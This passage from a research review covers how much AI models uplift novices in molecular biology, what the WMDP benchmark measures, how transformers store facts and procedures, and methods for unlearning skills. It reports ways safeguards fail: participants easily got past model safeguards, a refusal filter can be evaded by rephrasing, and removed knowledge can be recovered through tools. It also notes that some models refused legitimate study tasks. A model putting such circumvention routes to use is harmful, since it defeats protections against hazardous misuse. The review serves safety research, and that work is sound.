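Access to models raised novices' accuracy across all the tasks from about 5% to just over 17%. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) seems to be a ratio of odds, because the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. Safeguards did little to prevent this gain, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past them.

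It is harder to tell whether the models supplied facts or know-how. Many of the questions ask for every correct statement in a list, and a wrong choice can come from a missing fact as easily as from poor judgement about a procedure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues used language models to classify what participants had written. Participants with access to models corrected major errors more often, by 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67), but there was no significant difference in how often they explained things independently. The models therefore seem to have helped with know-how. Participants saw it differently, with 35% rating conceptual explanations the most useful kind of help and only 12% choosing error detection.

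Long-Form Virology was the only task in which models brought no gain. Both groups received the published paper that describes the method they needed, and the group with models scored slightly lower. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think that supplying the paper meant participants had to read and understand the method rather than search for it. If so, a good written procedure can replace much of what a model offers, and removing the procedure from the model would achieve little wherever users can easily find it in writing. The result is weak evidence, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and some models refused to help.

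### How much know-how fits into text

Models helped a lot on screen but little at the bench, and several things could explain the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Even on the computer-based tasks, models working alone often outscored novices using them. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from how people use the models, which practice or better interfaces could improve.

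Some laboratory skills are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the large trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. While preparing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, but it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later version, using o1, seemed to avoid this. A text model can't give users manual skill, and its only information about their equipment is what they tell it. Unlearning can therefore remove, at most, the help that written know-how gives.

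The written part still depends on facts. Participants in the large trial got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with molecular cloning, which involves choosing particular DNA fragments and reagents. The models often named the wrong ones, so a sound general plan was not enough for that task. Such details can be component facts with many harmless uses, but a procedure may fail without them, so misuse risk can depend on facts as well as procedures.

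Chan and colleagues report an analysis arguing that people overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, and that current models can accurately guide a user through a complete and dangerous virology procedure. The large trial gives this view a little support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But accurate guidance is still text, and the trial also showed that much can go wrong when people carry out written instructions.

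Models can also help people who already have the manual skills. In work by OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a harmless cloning protocol by proposing changes and analysing the results over several rounds of real experiments. Adapting a procedure in this way is part of procedural know-how, and the work was not held back by a beginner's lack of manual skill. Automation may eventually matter more. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments while researchers operated the bench. When a machine can carry out a program directly, a novice no longer has to follow written instructions by hand, at least for the steps the machine can perform.

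The models in the trials are now old. Los Alamos used o1, and both larger studies relied mainly on models available by mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Active Site, which ran the large laboratory trial, calls its result a "snapshot" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group in June 2026, beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI places the model in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Better scores don't establish how much a novice would gain in a laboratory today, but the small effects measured in 2025 are a poor guide to it.

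### What WMDP measures

Researchers who try to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge usually judge success by WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark. Two later checks raise doubts about what a low score means.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the texts released with WMDP as a forget set teach the answers to its questions. Hu and colleagues searched those texts for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches may be coincidences, as were four of the five cybersecurity matches they inspected. For example, "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in an unrelated document. The one real match concerned the first step in setting up a piece of software, for which the texts contained a similar command.

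From this they estimate that the forget set contains the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is weak because one real match in a sample of five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%, and a keyword search misses answers that the texts phrase differently. They did not inspect the biology matches. They also had a reason to find fault with the benchmark, since their own unlearning method lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3–5 points. Still, one of the questions they inspected asks for the output of a short computer program. Answering it requires tracing code, a general skill that a developer would want to keep, and a method that damaged this skill would appear to have removed hazardous knowledge.

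The other check concerns whether the questions are hazardous at all. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them, about one in six, did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, another which tool compresses files. A well-targeted method would leave those answers alone, so guessing level is the wrong goal. The model they used, Gemma 2 9B, originally got 58% of the cybersecurity questions right. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

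$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

If it answered all 20 harmless questions correctly, it would score about 37%. The classification is their own judgement and covers only cybersecurity, but the examples are hard to dispute. By their count, a model that falls to 25% has probably also lost some ordinary computing knowledge.

A lower WMDP score shows that a model has become worse at choosing correct answers about biology or cybersecurity. The model may have lost hazardous facts, harmless facts or a more general ability, and the score alone can't distinguish between these causes. It also doesn't show whether the model can still write, adapt or repair a procedure, since few of the questions test this. The score can even mislead someone who wants to remove a procedure and keep its component facts, because complete success would leave most of the WMDP answers intact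 and hardly change the score.

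## How language models represent facts, steps and procedures

A developer can remove a bread recipe from a model and keep the facts about yeast only if the model stores the two at least partly separately. In Anderson's theory of compiled rules, people can store procedures separately from facts, and language models might do something similar. Or they might write each recipe by recalling facts one at a time and using a general ability to order steps, in which case there would be no stored recipe to remove. Interpretability research has mostly studied much simpler tasks, such as recalling one fact or combining two.

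### Recalling a fact

Almost all current LLMs are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between tokens, so that in "the dough was cold, so it rose slowly" the model can connect "it" with "dough". The feed-forward part, also known as an MLP, then works on each token separately. In the form given by *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), leaving out constant terms, it turns an incoming activation vector $x$ into

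$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Training sets the keys $k_i$ and the values $v_i$. The layer compares $x$ with every key, and the function $\phi$ typically keeps strong matches and shrinks weak ones. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched $x$. In a simplified example, one key might match text about what yeast gives off, and its value would make "carbon" more likely as the next word.

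This view comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which found that keys in trained models respond to patterns people can recognise, mostly surface wording in the lower layers and meaning in the upper ones. The matching values, especially in the upper layers, favour words that tend to follow those patterns. Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, so they have the capacity to store many facts.

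The components that contribute most to recalling facts differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several families and found that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recalling facts than feed-forward layers do. An unlearning method that edits only feed-forward layers might therefore work on one family and miss much of the knowledge in another.

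### Starting a task

A model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, true:" will usually continue with "false" because it infers from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Researchers can transfer the inferred task to another prompt by copying the model's activations. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, did this for 14 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming a country's capital. They gave the model a few worked examples and recorded its activations at a middle layer just before it answered. They then used these to replace the activations at the same point in a prompt without examples, and the model did the task in most cases.

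Activations that work this way are called task vectors. Function vectors have a similar effect, but researchers build them from the output of a small set of attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the hypothesis that these heads carry a representation of the task through the network.

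A single vector for baking sourdough would be a convenient target for unlearning, but the vectors found so far work best for short tasks. On two of the 14 tasks tested, which involved counting the fruits or colours in a list, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with examples. When a task combined different subtasks, the vector covered only the first. The model formed representations of the later subtasks when it reached them, and seemed to spread those representations over several tokens. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) reports that, on one task, the vectors for more complex relations became hard to tell apart. *CoT Vectors* (2025) improved written multi-step reasoning with vectors of this kind, but the results were unstable in the middle layers.

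A task vector also seems to start a task without containing all the information the task needs. The vector for naming capitals works for any country, so the capitals are presumably stored elsewhere in the weights. If a sourdough vector existed, blocking it might only suppress the recipe, stopping the model from beginning it while leaving the quantities and rising times in place.

### Chaining facts silently and in writing

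A procedure requires a model to combine facts. The simplest case is a two-hop question, where one fact supplies the subject of another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate examples, then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts and could usually answer if allowed to write down the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included hundreds of similar questions with direct answers.

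The failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. They could combine two invented facts without writing out the steps if both had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. Balesni and colleagues tried training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the model would retrieve them in the right order, but this didn't help.

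*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small transformer trained from scratch on symbolic facts. Its lower layers found the intermediate answer, equivalent to "Hay" in the example, and its upper layers then had to look up a second fact about it. But if that fact had appeared in training only as a single question, the lower layers had looked it up, and the upper layers had only needed to convert the answer into output. The model combined facts reliably when the second fact had also appeared in two-hop training examples, and failed when it had not. Running the same layers twice largely fixed the problem. This suggests that a model may need to store a fact in more than one place to use it in different ways, and that an unlearning method could remove one copy without the other.

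Models may not work through longer chains of facts one hop at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied activations into a second prompt to see what the model could read from them. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question, while the first intermediate answer became readable only at layer 5.6, at the token naming the subject. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. A model can therefore get the result of a chain without going through every fact in it, much as a compiled rule does in Taatgen and Lee's simulation.

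Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them correctly either. In Liu and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 8B knew every fact needed for 2,508 questions and answered 1,214 of them (48%) correctly.

Larger models are better at chaining facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, tested this on real facts with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

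| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All models scored at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were raised by adding meaningless filler text after the question. Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. The tester couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning and discarded answers that contained any, so there is a small chance that some of the remaining answers used hidden reasoning.

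Smaller models still struggle with multi-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion weights on a very simple two-hop question about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that small models could learn chains of up to four hops, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

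A model can work out a recipe step by step as it writes. Once it has written "mix the flour and water", those words become part of its input, and it can use them to work out the next step. A model that can't combine its facts about yeast and ovens when it answers immediately might still do so over a page of reasoning. A test of whether procedural know-how has been removed should therefore let the model write out its reasoning.

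### Tracing answers back to training documents

Another way to compare facts and procedures is to ask which training documents a model relies on for each. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with influence functions. An influence function estimates the effect of retraining a model without a given document, but needs only the trained model. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of a particular answer, the influence of a document $x$ is

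$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x;\theta).$$

The first factor shows which weight changes make the answer more likely. The last factor, the gradient of the loss on the document, determines how training on the document changes the weights. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. A high score means that counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more probable. Ruis and colleagues had to approximate $H$, and they considered only the feed-forward weights.

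The study used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its steps. In the reasoning questions, both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also had to do two-step arithmetic, and the larger one had to solve linear equations. The study ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer.

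For factual questions, each model relied on mostly different documents for each question, and these often stated the answer. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the same search found the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Missing data doesn't fully explain this result, because a search of a random part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that had little influence.

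The influential documents for reasoning tended to show how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, documents that gave the method in code or mathematics were among the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly did not find this pattern. Each document also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

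Documents that helped with slope problems generally didn't help with other kinds of reasoning, so the models had learned something specific to slopes that an unlearning method could in principle target. But many documents each contributed a little to that knowledge, so a developer whose forget set consists of complete instructions for making one product might miss much of it.

The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant and the correlations were strong. Their evidence is also limited to simple mathematics, in which one short formula can be the whole procedure.

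### Skills in separate parts of a small model

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines where models store procedural know-how. Its "procedural data" is sequences of symbols produced by simple rules, such as matching brackets, repeating the input or removing duplicates. What a model learns from these rules is closer to a general skill than to a recipe. The researchers trained tiny transformers, most with just two layers, on one kind of data each. They then copied all or part of the weights into a new model, filled in the rest at random, and trained the whole model on a different task.

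Copying some of the weights often worked better than copying all of them. Copying only the attention weights from a model trained on repetition raised accuracy at finding an item in a long sequence to 99.0%, compared with 18.8% for copying all the weights. The feed-forward weights were more useful for adding numbers with their digits reversed. Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention weights from a model trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward weights from one trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes according to a fixed rule. The table shows average accuracy after the final training.

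| Weights copied | Finding an item (%) | Addition (%) | Reversed addition (%) | Sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, from duplicates model | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Attention only, from duplicates model | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| All, from automaton model | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from duplicates model, feed-forward from automaton model | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

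The combined model did reasonably well on all four tasks, which no single source model did, although some results varied a lot between runs. Adding random noise to the copied weights reduced the benefit, so the benefit depended on their precise structure. In these models, researchers could separate and recombine the parts that held different skills. Working with models of up to 1.3 billion weights, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues later found useful structure in both attention and feed-forward layers (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026). But the parts in these experiments came from models that had each learned just one rule. A commercial LLM learns baking, brewing and biology together, and nothing in its training requires it to keep them apart.

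### Whether skills can be removed like facts

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger thinks the difference between facts and skills matters less than it seems. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), he argues that most skills depend on specific pieces of information. A model can't write Python without knowing the language's syntax, and it can't write a recursive function (one that calls itself) without knowing certain patterns, unless it can rediscover them. Roger thinks developers could remove this information from a model in the same way as more obviously factual information.

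A commenter replied that memorized facts and learned skills probably use different circuits (groups of weights that work together on a task). The model has to store each unrelated fact, such as a person's birthday, because no rule would help work it out, whereas a skill can rely on a general mechanism. The commenter suggested that skills could therefore be easier to remove, since researchers had already located and edited the circuits for a few skills but had struggled to interpret large collections of facts. Methods that unlearn a skill by editing particular "skill neurons" depend on something like this being true.

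The most informative test comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split each weight matrix $W$ into simple components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top},$$

and estimated for each one how sharply the model's average loss curves when that component changes. Components that many different texts use have high curvature. Those that matter to only a few texts look almost flat, because their effects largely disappear in the average. Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest components from three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and measured how much of its original performance it kept.

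| Ability | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16 |

One edit damaged factual recall but left logical reasoning almost untouched, which supports the reply to Roger. But the same edit damaged arithmetic, which is also a skill, even more than recall. In one example, the edited model set out every step of a word problem about sheep correctly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized sums or calculated them with narrow, specialised weights. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) supports a view closer to Roger's, tracing arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each follow a simple rule about the numbers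 involved.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner separation between recall and reasoning, but its results only weakly support separate circuits. Disabling the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were most active in recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning by only 2%, while disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. The tests used only 30 questions of each kind, so each of the larger drops amounts to four or five questions. The paper also locates reasoning mainly in the later layers, yet it lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 as consistently specialised in reasoning.

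Ruis and colleagues' findings are consistent with facts and methods being either separate or overlapping in a model. The model learned facts and methods from different kinds of document, as one would expect if it learned them differently. However, the influence of the documents that taught methods showed up in the feed-forward weights, where facts also tend to be stored, so facts and methods may share many of the same weights.

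The evidence suggests that "skill" is too broad a category to settle the dispute. General logic seems fairly separate from stored facts, while arithmetic behaves much more like them. A recipe probably involves both kinds of skill. Its exact quantities and rising times resemble facts, and Roger's argument applies to them well. The edit by Merullo and colleagues did the most damage to rare facts, such as the names of companies' chief executives, so unusual details of a procedure might also depend on narrow sets of weights. But their edit removed rare knowledge of every kind, whereas a developer would need to remove only the details of one recipe. The order of the steps may need no stored information if the model can work it out through general reasoning.

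Roger says unlearning can't prevent a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden use, or from rediscovering or being told what was removed. Rediscovery includes reassembling the removed knowledge from benign knowledge, as Barez and colleagues describe.

### From short problems to long procedures

Researchers have also looked for the mechanisms behind multi-step reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed attention heads one at a time from a late layer of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on elementary word problems. Removing certain heads cut accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while removing most others made little difference. Such heads would be a poor target for unlearning a procedure, because the model also needs them for harmless problems. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that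 when a model reasons through several steps without writing them out, it relies on several components that each handle a different phase.

Models don't seem to hold a complete plan before they start writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of later steps in models' activations before their written reasoning began, and concluded that the models had probably not yet worked out the full path. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that the models it tested could discover and carry out at most eight planning steps without writing them down or being trained on the intermediate steps. If models write recipes in the same way, the whole procedure may never be in the activations at once, and a researcher who looked only at the start of an answer would miss the later steps.

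The steps in these experiments are far simpler than those in baking, although eight steps would be enough for a simple loaf. Each has one right answer, with no quantities to adjust or problems to diagnose. In how-to procedures like those that Chang and colleagues collected, each step can depend on materials, timing and what happened earlier. None of the studies described here traced a procedure of that kind through a model's weights, or compared the weights behind it with those behind its component facts. They make it plausible that the two sets of weights are partly separate, but they don't show how much of a real recipe a developer could remove before the model's knowledge of yeast got worse.

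## Unlearning a whole skill

Researchers have tried to remove abilities from models without fully understanding how models store them. They first have to specify the target, which is harder for a procedure than for a fact. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) represent what a model knows about a target as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). They ask the model for triples about the target, discard any that the original model doesn't accept as true, and make the rest less probable with gradient ascent or NPO. They do the same with whole sentences about the target. The method worked on real and invented people, but Yamashita and colleagues concede that triples may not easily capture procedural knowledge, which they leave for future work.

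A triple can hold part of a sourdough recipe, such as (shaping, comes after, first rise). But how long that rise should last depends on the temperature, the amount of starter and the look of the dough, and no single triple links all of these. The method would also collect every triple that mentions sourdough, including (sourdough starter, contains, wild yeast), which is a component fact the developer wants to keep.

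The usual alternative is to specify the skill by examples. Qiu and colleagues observe that researchers generally turn requests to remove abstract targets, including capabilities, into sets of samples. The forget set then contains examples of the model using the skill, and the method targets whatever distinguishes them from the retain set. If the retain set contains none of the facts that the skill uses, nothing stops the method from removing those facts too.

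### Deleting neurons

An early method of this kind was selective pruning, from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. A neuron here is one key in a feed-forward layer together with its value, and its activation $z_n$ is the weight that the value receives. They measured a neuron's importance for a dataset $D$ by the average size of its activation, then compared its importance for the two sets:

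$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that is very active on computer code and barely active on ordinary text gets a high score. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the damaged model and repeated the process. Recalculating matters because other neurons sometimes begin to perform the function of the deleted ones.

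In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion weights, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. Stopping when general text had lost only 5% reduced accuracy on code by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove one procedure, such as making sourdough, without damaging closely related skills, such as other kinds of baking.

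Pochinkov and Schoots measured accuracy as next-token prediction, so their results don't show how many working programs the pruned models could still write. The results also don't show whether a pruned model could still explain what a loop is, because the general text, from which the researchers had filtered out most code, is too broad to test that.

### Adjusting and blocking activations

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) found neurons in a small Gemma model that responded to both programming keywords and numbers, so deleting them to remove coding could damage arithmetic. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, instead changes the neurons' values while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

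The method records each neuron's input value $v$ on examples of the skill to forget and the skill to retain, and fits a bell curve to each set of values. The curves have means $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ and standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$. When the model later processes a query, the method checks which curve makes the current value more likely. If it is the retain curve, the value stays as it is. If it is the forget curve, the method usually replaces the value with

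$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

Suppose that a neuron's values average 3 on code and 0 on mathematics, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 4 is typical of code, at one standard deviation above the average. The method changes it to −1, which is typical of mathematics but one standard deviation below the average. It makes this change with probability $p_f/(p_f+p_r)$, where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the heights of the code and mathematics curves at the original value $v$. In the experiments on code and mathematics, the method adjusted at most 3% of neurons, choosing those whose averages differed most between the two.

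Neuron Adjust did well at removing English, Spanish or Hindi from Llama 3 8B, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also harmed one or more of the other languages. Li, Sun and Weng suggest that the model may use shared neuron values for these languages. The method also treats each neuron separately, so it can alter values in a query unrelated to the target.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons in a layer together. It records the vector of their activations for each forget example and calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every neuron $i$. It then draws a box around the examples:

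$$B = \{u : |u_i - \mu_i| < \alpha\,\sigma_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes a larger box. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with $\alpha = 15$ contained nearly all the elementary mathematics questions, and the box contained no coding questions until $\alpha$ exceeded 20. If a new query falls inside the box, the system stops the model and returns a fixed message that the query is not valid.

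For most of the skills tested, this reduced performance on the target skill by over 80% and on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. These are relative drops, so an 80% drop would take a model from 50% correct to 10%. Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best result.

Key Space Detection suppresses the skill without removing it. It recognises a query and refuses to answer, but the weights that would have produced the answer are still there, so someone who has them can run the model without the detector. Even with the detector in place, a request phrased unlike the forget examples might fall outside the box, and the model would then answer with its full ability. The 80% figure therefore mainly measures how well the detector recognises test questions, which came from the same collections as its examples. A provider that controls access to its model may still find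 such a filter useful.

The MMLU check gives little information about the facts a skill uses. A box drawn around questions about making bread might also block a question about why cold slows yeast. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that the box may block some unknown capabilities, and that finer analysis is needed to remove one skill while keeping another that depends closely on it.

### Removing the use of one tool

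Some models learn to use tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a weather service. A developer may want a model to stop using a tool, for example because the tool has a security flaw. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) treats this as removing a skill rather than a set of training samples. It sets three requirements: the model should know no more about the tool than it did before it was trained to use tools, still use the other tools, and keep its general abilities.

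The ToolDelete method uses the version of the model from before the tool training to generate answers to requests that call for the unwanted tool. One variant trains the current model to imitate those answers while continuing to train it on the tools it should keep. Another trains it on preference pairs that favour the earlier version's answer for the unwanted tool and the current model's answer for the other tools. A further step adjusts the weights to restore general abilities.

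In one set of results, ToolDelete lowered the score on the tools to be forgotten from 75.7 to 28.7. A model retrained without those tools scored 38.5, presumably because it could apply what it had learned from other tools. Under the strict definition of unlearning, the model should match the retrained one, so ToolDelete lowered the score too far. A developer who wants the ability gone would prefer the lower score, provided the model hasn't also lost some of its general ability to use tools.

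ToolDelete benefits from an earlier version of the model that lacks the skill but has nearly everything else, because developers trained the model to use tools in a separate, later stage. There is usually no earlier version of an LLM with knowledge of yeast and ovens but not of bread, since training covers all of them together. Cheng and Amiri tested the model's other knowledge only with general benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the model could still describe what a forgotten tool does.

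*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tested knowledge closer to the target by trying to make coding models forget outdated commands for calling software libraries. In a Qwen2.5 coding model, gradient ascent lowered one score for outdated commands from 33.9 to 2.0, but the corresponding score for other commands also fell, from 20.0 to 4.0. Gradient difference, which adds a retention loss, lowered the first score to 5.1 and raised the second to 35.8. Training on the right retain set therefore protected neighbouring knowledge that gradient ascent alone largely destroyed.

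A model can also use a skill it has kept to recover facts that were removed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used NPO to make models forget the contents of certain books, and their score on those books fell from 37.9 to 9.7. When the same models could use tools such as web search, the score rose to 29.8. Further training penalised the models for looking up the forgotten material. In a similar test on public figures, this training lowered the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5.

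*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that giving unlearned models access to tools lowered their scores on the forgotten material but also made them much less useful in general. Unlearning the facts seemed to change how the models used tools, so removing facts may damage a skill that nobody targeted.

### Reasoning that gives away the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Standard unlearning methods train on documents or short answers and may change the trace very little. A model could correctly work out in its trace how long to let a dough rise, then say it doesn't know.

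In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this leak in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They applied RMU, the method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, and tested the models on WMDP. Another language model sorted the reasoning traces into four groups: those that contained only irrelevant material, those that added relevant knowledge, those that correctly ruled out a wrong option and those that pointed to the right one. In the smaller model, RMU reduced final-answer accuracy to 30.7%, not far above guessing, but 19.7% of the traces still leaked something. It barely helped to make the model begin with an empty trace or to discourage it from using words such as "wait", which often accompany reconsideration.

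Wang and colleagues' method, R²MU, adds two losses to RMU. The first applies RMU's forgetting loss to reasoning traces, which they produce by splitting each forget text into pieces and prompting the model to reason about each one. Used alone, this loss also destroys reasoning on other subjects, so the second applies RMU's retention loss to worked solutions to math problems.

The table gives the main results. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests and one in science.

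| Model and method | Traces that leak (%) | Final answers correct on WMDP (%) | Reasoning (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| R²MU without the second loss | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| 14 billion weights, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
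| R²MU without the second loss | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

R²MU almost eliminated the leaks and kept most of the reasoning ability, at least on subjects close to the mathematics used to protect it. MMLU fell by five to seven points, about as much as with RMU alone. Wang and colleagues did not separately test harmless biology, so the drop could reflect the loss of facts that a developer would want to keep. They also left open whether further training would restore the knowledge.

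The low leak rates may partly reflect a broken model. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to the same 8-billion-weight model to remove facts about invented authors. On 95–100% of questions about those authors, the model's reasoning became incoherent or repetitive, often without reaching an answer. Wang and colleagues counted a trace as unlearned if it contained only irrelevant material, so gibberish would count. A model that doesn't know how to make bread should still attempt a recipe and get it wrong, so gibberish is poor evidence of selective forgetting.

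REDaCT, the October 2026 method that Maccoby and Wang propose instead, leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals forgotten material, the system cuts off the rest of the trace, inserts a learned vector as if it were a word, and lets the model continue from there. It can repeat this up to three times. The loss for learning the vector is

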